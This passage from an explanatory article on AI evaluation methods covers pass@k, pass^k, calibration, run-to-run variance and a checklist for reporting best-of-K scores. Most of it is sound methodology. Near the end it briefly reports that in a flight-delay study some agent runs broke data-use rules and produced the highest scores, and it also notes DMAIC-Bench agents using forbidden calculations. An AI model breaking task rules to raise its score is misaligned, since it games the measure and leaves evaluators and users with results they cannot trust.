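Coding agents show a smaller but substantial gap. In *BC-Bench*, Sun and Hansen (2026) gave agents 101 bugs to fix in Microsoft's business software, with five runs per bug. Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code had the highest average success rate, 68.5%, but fixed only 49.5% of the bugs on all five runs (pass^5). The same model in GitHub Copilot averaged 65.1% and had a pass^5 of 50.5%. The difference in pass^5 is a single bug, too small to rank the two agents, but Claude Code's 3-point lead in average success rate did not come with greater reliability.

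Sun and Hansen chose not to report pass@k, because engineers care more about whether an agent works when they ask than about whether one of many retries succeeds. Their pass^5 is somewhat generous, however, because they repeated any run that never finished or produced no submission until they got a submission. They did not count the original run as a failure, although an engineer waiting for a fix would.

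### Changed inputs

Repeated runs can't measure consistency for beam search on a fixed input, because every run returns the same list and pass^k equals top-1 accuracy for every k. The evaluator has to vary the input instead.

For a parser, the evaluator could reword "how far is the coffee shop" as "what's the distance to the coffee shop". For an integral, the evaluator could rename the variable or change a coefficient, as Welleck and colleagues did. If the evaluator draws n variants at random from a defined set and runs each once, the pass^k formula still applies, with c as the number of variants whose first answer is correct. The estimate then describes reliability across that set, so a report has to explain how the evaluator made the variants.

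*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) combines changed inputs with repeated runs. The test has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with one original and three variants that change names, layouts or details. A variant may have a different answer, but it should need the same skill and be about as hard.

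They ran 18 models six times on each question. Their main score, family pass^4, is the chance that four attempts at each of the four questions all succeed, which makes 16 successes in a row. They compute it by multiplying the pass^4 estimates of the four questions. These are the five best models, with Claude Opus 5.5 added for comparison:

| Model | One attempt | Four attempts at one question | Four attempts at each of four variants |
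|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The top five averaged 85.8% on the last score, although each solved at least one question in every family. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 differ by 6.6 points on single attempts, but by 29.4 points when all 16 attempts must succeed. Refusals account for 4.4 of those 29.4 points.

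On any given question, GPT-6.2 Astra is either nearly always right or nearly always wrong, so repeating the question lowers its score by only 0.3 points. Adding the variants lowers the score by another 5.1 points. Repeated runs alone would have made the model look almost perfectly reliable. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from questions that a model failed on all six runs, and the rest came from questions it failed on only some runs.

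Testing one wording also would not have revealed which families a model would fail. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four questions. Sometimes the variant itself seems to have been harder. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 failed runs, compared with 11 for the other three questions combined. Kelly and colleagues had checked that family by hand and found no ambiguity, so a change that looks superficial to a person can evidently still make a question harder for a model.

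The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. This makes the test harder than ordinary requests, so the 86% does not estimate how often these models fail in everyday use. Human raters got 90.8% of the original questions right without a calculator or other tools, but they tried each question only once and did not try the variants, so the two figures don't show that the models do worse than people.

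### Confidence in the first answer

The answers in a beam also have probabilities, so an evaluator can check whether the system's confidence in its first answer matches how often that answer is right. A system is calibrated if about 90% of the answers it gives with a confidence of about 0.9 are correct, and likewise at other confidence levels. To test this, the evaluator sorts the first answers into bands by confidence and compares each band's average confidence with its accuracy.

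Suppose a parser's first answer is right for 60 of 100 requests:

| Confidence | Requests | Correct first answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 36 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 30 | 6 |

This parser is perfectly calibrated. An assistant that acted only at a confidence of 0.9, and asked the user otherwise, would handle 40 requests alone and get 90% of them right. A second parser with the same top-1 accuracy might give every answer a confidence of 0.9. It would be overconfident by 30 points, and no confidence cut-off could separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

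Calibration alone is not enough. A third parser that gave every answer a confidence of 0.6 would also be perfectly calibrated, since 60% of its answers are right, but its confidence would be just as useless for deciding when to act. The evaluator should therefore also report accuracy on answers with confidence above a cut-off, and the share of inputs those answers cover. Peng and colleagues note that some question-answering systems already use calibrated confidence this way, declining to answer when it is low.

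The raw probability of a beam's first candidate is often a poor measure of confidence. It shrinks as outputs get longer, and it can be too low when several correct candidates split the probability. Adding the probabilities of equivalent candidates helps with the second problem, and rescaling on held-out data can help with both. The raw probability can also be far too high, as it was on Welleck's exponential integrals.

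An evaluator needs to measure a model's confidence in its right answers as well as its wrong ones. Kelly and colleagues found that Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the failures they examined, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. That could make it easier to know when to distrust Anthropic's models. But the researchers did not label the correct responses, so these models may express more doubt about everything.

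### Harmless variation and cheap retries

One objection to pass^k is that it is too strict. Two good programs for the same task can look quite different, and one failure in eight attempts hardly matters to someone who can easily try again.

Pass^k requires the checker to accept all k outputs, but the outputs can differ. In τ-bench, for example, the agent can handle the conversation in any way, as long as the database ends up correct and the customer gets the right information. Pass^k can still penalize harmless variation if the checker rejects outputs that would meet the user's needs. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of good outputs, a system that never makes a mistake gets a pass^8 of 0.98⁸, or 85%. Wrongly rejected outputs lower pass^k the most, while wrongly accepted outputs raise pass@k the most.

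DMAIC-Bench probably has this problem to some degree. Its automatic scorer counts any forbidden calculation as a failure, even if the agent leaves the result out of its report. Experts read 32 reports from runs that failed this way and found that 15 had left out the invalid result or used an acceptable alternative. The remedy is to check what the user receives and to state in the instructions what counts as success. Dropping the consistency measure would hide the failures in the other 17 reports, which relied on invalid evidence.

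An evaluator can treat the whole procedure, including retries, as one attempt. For example, an agent that succeeds on a task 70% of the time has a pass^8 of 5.8%. If a reliable check detects failures and the agent can try up to three times, each procedure succeeds with probability 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%, and pass^8 rises to 80%. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measured agents this way, allowing up to five retries, and pass^3 rose by 6 to 14 points even though the agents were not told what had gone wrong. The benchmark's own evaluation triggered the retries, so a user would need another way to detect failures.

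Retries also have to be harmless. In τ-bench's shop, a customer can exchange items from a delivered order only once. In one run, a customer wanted to exchange two items, but the agent exchanged only the first. It could then no longer exchange the second, and another attempt could not have fixed the mistake.

When failures do little harm and are easy to spot, a lower threshold in G-Pass@k or plain pass@1 may describe the user's experience better than pass^8. The choice of k should match how the system will be used. A nightly job that must work for 30 days in a row needs k = 30, and even with a success probability of 0.99 each night, it has only a 74% chance of getting through the month without a failure.

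## Comparing models and reporting the result

Comparisons of best-of-K scores often go wrong because the two scores use different values of K. Yadav, Beniwal and Singh (2024), in *PythonSaga*, tested models on 185 Python problems and drew 20 samples per problem from each. Three of their results are:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.4% | 33.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.2% | 23.8% |
| Code Llama Python 13B | 4.1% | 15.1% |

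GPT-4 leads in both columns. But Code Llama's pass@10 (15.1%) is higher than GPT-4's pass@1 (12.4%), so a reader who compared those two figures would put Code Llama ahead, although it succeeds only a third as often as GPT-4 on a single attempt. Comparing a width-50 beam with Mathematica's single answer raised the same problem, although in that case a program could check the candidates.

Using the same K for both models prevents either from gaining a false lead from a larger K, but their order can still change with K, as it did for Tellina and CopyNet. Here, Llama 3 scored higher than Deepseek Coder on pass@1 (3.7% against 3.4%) but lower on pass@10 (11.3% against 14.2%).

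### Different numbers of samples

Published scores also rest on different numbers of samples. Yadav and colleagues point out that the team behind StarCoder, an open code model, drew 200 samples per problem from open models but only 20 from models it reached through a company's API. Scores based on 20 samples are noisier. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* derives the exact variance of the pass@k estimate for one problem. With q = 1 − p, it is

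variance = Σ_r [C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)] × (q^(2k − r) − q^(2k)), for r from 1 to k

The part in square brackets is the chance that two random sets of k samples have exactly r samples in common. If a single sample had a 5% chance of solving each of the 164 HumanEval problems, the benchmark's pass@10 score would have a standard deviation of 2.5 points with 20 samples per problem and 0.8 points with 200.

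The evaluator has to substitute c/n for p. This gives a standard error of zero when all samples fail or all succeed, even though p may not be 0 or 1.

Twenty samples per problem are also too few to determine pass@100. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that when k is larger than n, the success counts are generally consistent with a range of pass@k values. Suppose a model fails all 20 attempts on half the problems. If it can never solve those problems and always solves the rest, its pass@100 is 50%. If it has a 3.4% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, its pass@100 is 97%. The full set of counts would rule out one of these extremes, but it usually wouldn't rule out every case in between.

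### How long a ranking takes to settle

In *Don't Pass@k* (ICLR 2026), Hariri and colleagues measured how many trials it takes for a ranking of models to stop changing. They ran each of 11 models 80 times on every problem from four mathematics contests: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and BrUMO 2025. They ranked the models after each trial and recorded when the ranking reached its final order and stayed there. They repeated this for 100,000 resampled sequences of the trials.

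The recommended score is a Bayesian average. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each problem's results, so 8 successes in 10 runs become 9 in 12, or 75%. It then averages over problems. The imaginary results pull every model's average towards 50% by the same proportion, so the models rank exactly as they would by average accuracy (pass@1). The method mainly adds a measure of uncertainty, which lets the evaluator call two models tied when the difference between their scores is too small to trust.

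On HMMT, the ranking by Bayesian average settled after a mean of 44.2 trials, compared with 69.5 for the best of pass@2, pass@4 and pass@8. On BrUMO, the means were 27.1 and 48.5. On both AIME contests, pass@k rankings often failed to settle within 80 trials. The Bayesian average also failed to settle on AIME 2025 according to the paper's main text, but it converged according to a figure caption.

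This test favours the Bayesian average, because the researchers took its ranking after 80 trials as the correct one. Pass@8 measures something else, so some of the failures to settle may be real disagreements between the two scores. Dragoi's models A and B, for example, tie on average accuracy, but A is far ahead on pass@8, and more trials would only confirm that lead. Noise is still part of the explanation, because pass@k took longer to reach the final ranking in a simulation where all the scores eventually produced the same one. A fairer test would compare early pass@8 rankings with the pass@8 ranking after all 80 trials.

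Telling similar models apart takes many trials, even when they are compared by average accuracy. The researchers simulated two models with true accuracies of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 problems. After 80 trials per problem, the better model ranked first only 83.7% of the time, and raising this to about 95% took 199 trials. When they allowed for uncertainty in the real results on AIME 2025, 20 models fell into 11 ranks, with five models sharing fifth place.

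### More runs are not more problems

More trials cannot make up for a small set of problems. In the same study, the model gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting ranked 8th of 20 on AIME 2025 and 17th on HMMT.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* separates the two sources of uncertainty in a simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The average score has a standard error of 2.0 points as an estimate for those 20 tasks alone, and more runs can make this error arbitrarily small. The standard error is 7.3 points as an estimate for tasks of that kind in general, because another 20 tasks might be easier or harder, and more runs barely reduce it. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would give 2.5 points, about a third of the correct figure for tasks in general.

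The same paper compares a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on 507 business tasks in five areas. The trained model led on pass@1 in every area, by 4 to 15 points. At pass@5 its overall lead was no longer statistically significant, and at pass@20 it had almost disappeared, so a report that gave only pass@20 would have hidden the pass@1 improvement.

### How much single runs vary

Most papers on agents run each task once and call the result pass@1. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested how much that result depends on luck. They ran 12 configurations ten times each on the 500 GitHub issues in SWE-bench Verified. The configurations were the combinations of three models, two temperatures and two scaffolds (programs that give a model its tools and carry out its actions). The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0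 percentage points, depending on the configuration. In one configuration, Qwen3-32B's scores ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation, because tiny numerical differences can still change a token. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the first 93 tokens were identical. In one run, the model then searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

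Bjarnason and colleagues also calculate how many runs a comparison needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about 16 × (s/d)² runs, where s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the difference to detect. The median standard deviation in their experiments was 1.5 points, so detecting a 2-point difference takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes about 36. These figures assume 500 tasks. With 30 tasks of the same mix, the standard deviation would be about 6 points, and detecting a 2-point difference would take nearly 150 runs per agent.

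The scaffold affected the score far more than chance did. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the issues with one scaffold and 34.9% with the other, so a score describes the whole configuration, not just the model.

More recent agents' scores also vary between runs. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark for building web applications, reports a gap of 0.001 between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, though each model's score varies by about 0.025 between runs. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents make programs run faster, the standard deviation between runs was 2.5 to 4.4 points. Some of that variation came from the scoring. When the researchers scored the same submissions again, the results varied by about 1.5 points, and ten submissions changed between correct and incorrect.

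A few runs can be enough to get a better output even when they are far too few to rank agents. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six agent–model pairings 52 times. When two pairings were compared on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. But keeping the best of three attempts, chosen on separate data, reliably improved the predictions.

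### Counting tests as attempts

Another mistake is to put the wrong counts into the pass@k formula. Jiang and colleagues describe it in *Beyond Pass@k*, a paper on coding agents that shares its title with Dragoi's. The faulty version takes a single program and enters its number of unit tests as n, in place of the number of attempts, and the number of tests passed as c, in place of the number of successful attempts. Two of their examples show the effect:

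| Program | Tests passed | "Pass@5" from test counts | Does the program work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 10 | 1 − 6/252 = 97.6% | No |
| B | 2 of 5 | 100% | No |

The faulty figure is the chance that five tests picked at random include at least one the program passed. Program B failed only three tests, so any five must include a pass. The correct inputs for each program are n = 1 and c = 0, which give a pass@1 of 0. One attempt is not enough to estimate pass@5.

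In a simulation with eight attempts per task, the faulty method gave three agents scores of 96% to 98%, while the correct inputs gave 0% to 12.5%. Jiang and colleagues call the faulty method current practice, but the only faulty code they present comes from their own benchmark, so it is unclear how common the mistake is. They call the corrected score reliability@k, which is misleading because the score is ordinary pass@k and needs only one success in k attempts.

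They also tried the agent on five real GitHub issues. Its submissions passed 80% of the tests on average but resolved only one issue. One failed submission passed 644 of 646 tests. Those 644 checked that existing features still worked, and the two it failed were the only ones that checked the fix.

### What a report should state

A reader needs nine pieces of information to interpret a best-of-K score or compare it with another:

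1. Top-1 accuracy for the same configuration and problems. Without it, the reader cannot tell what a single output is worth or how much the extra candidates added.
2. The value of K, next to every score. "Accuracy" alone invites the comparison of Code Llama's ten attempts with GPT-4's one.
3. The beam width b or the number of samples n, and how the system drew them. Changing b changes the search, while n determines how precise the estimate is. The way of drawing samples can also rule out the usual formula. *QuasiMoTTo* (2026), for example, deliberately draws samples that depend on each other and needs a different estimator for pass@k.
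4. The temperature and any cutoff on improbable tokens, for each K. Otherwise a gain from tuning the temperature can look like a gain from extra attempts.
5. The treatment of duplicates. Removing them can raise a beam's score, and it distorts the estimate for random samples.
6. The selector. If the scoring tests or the answer key choose the candidate, the score is an upper limit for a user who has neither. If the system has its own selector, the report should give the accuracy of the answers it returns.
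7. The verifier and its error rate, which people can estimate by checking a random sample of accepted and rejected outputs. Each extra candidate is another chance for a false positive. In the flight-delay study, 10 of 312 runs broke the rules on using data, and they included the seven highest scores, so picking the best score without checking for violations would favour rule-breakers.
8. The cost of generating and checking all K candidates. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that the same job on the same model cost $0.08 per run with one agent and $1.86 with another, mostly because of how much of the input the provider could reuse from its cache.
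9. An interval for each score and for the difference between systems. The report should say whether the interval covers only new runs of the same problems or also new problems.

Publishing n and c for every problem would also let readers compute pass@k for any K up to n, as well as pass^k and their own intervals.

### The list applied to a 2026 paper

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested whether language models can turn engineering requirements into formulas in linear temporal logic, which describes how a system must behave over time. For example, G(a -> F b) means that whenever a happens, b must eventually follow. They gave six models 15 requirements from real specification documents, collected five formulas per model and requirement, and judged all 450 by hand.

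| Item | What the paper gives | What it means for a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | Pass@1 from the same samples | The reader can see what one output is worth |
| K | 1, 3 and 5 | Models can be compared at equal K |
| Samples | n = 5, in separate sessions | At K = 5, each requirement counts as 0 or 1, so the score is noisy |
| Temperature | Not stated | Another team may get different scores |
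| Duplicates | Kept, with a measure of how often formulas match | The formula's inputs are valid |
| Selector | None tested | Pass@3 and pass@5 assume someone can spot the right formula |
| Verifier | Human judgement, with no error rate | Some verdicts may be wrong |
| Cost | Not stated | The reader cannot weigh a cheap model against an expensive one |
| Intervals | None | Small differences may be noise |

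An engineer who will use the first output should look at pass@1. GPT 5.2 had the highest pass@1 of the six models, at 83%, so about 17% of its formulas were wrong. Newcomb and Ochoa also consider pass@1 the most relevant score for industry, because choosing among several formulas requires someone who understands temporal logic.

GPT 5-mini scored 63% on pass@1 and 87% on pass@5. Its pass@5 is higher than GPT 5.2's pass@1, but an engineer who switched to GPT 5-mini and used its first output would get more than twice as many wrong formulas. When at least one of GPT 5-mini's five outputs is correct, the engineer would have to pick a correct one about 95% of the time to match the accuracy of GPT 5.2's first output. A random choice would be correct in 72% of those cases. The paper suggests that explanations written by the model and a tool that draws formulas as timelines could help people choose,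 but it does not measure how well people choose with them.

The scores are too imprecise to rank the best models. GPT 5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro on pass@1 by 83% to 81%, a difference of one formula out of 75. On pass@5, the difference between 93% and 87% is one requirement out of 15. Averaged over all six models, pass@1 is about 75%, with a standard error of roughly 7 points if the requirements are treated as a random sample. Newcomb and Ochoa chose the requirements for variety, so that figure is only a rough guide to how the models would do on another company's requirements.

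Accuracy also varied widely between requirements, which the average does not show. For two of the 15 requirements, every formula was correct, but for one that allowed a manual override except under two conditions, only 5 of 30 were. A typical wrong formula required the override to be available when neither condition held but did not forbid it when one did, so a system that allowed the override at the wrong time would still satisfy the formula. Four of the six models failed this requirement on all five attempts, so even an expert choosing among their outputs would have had no correct formula to pick.
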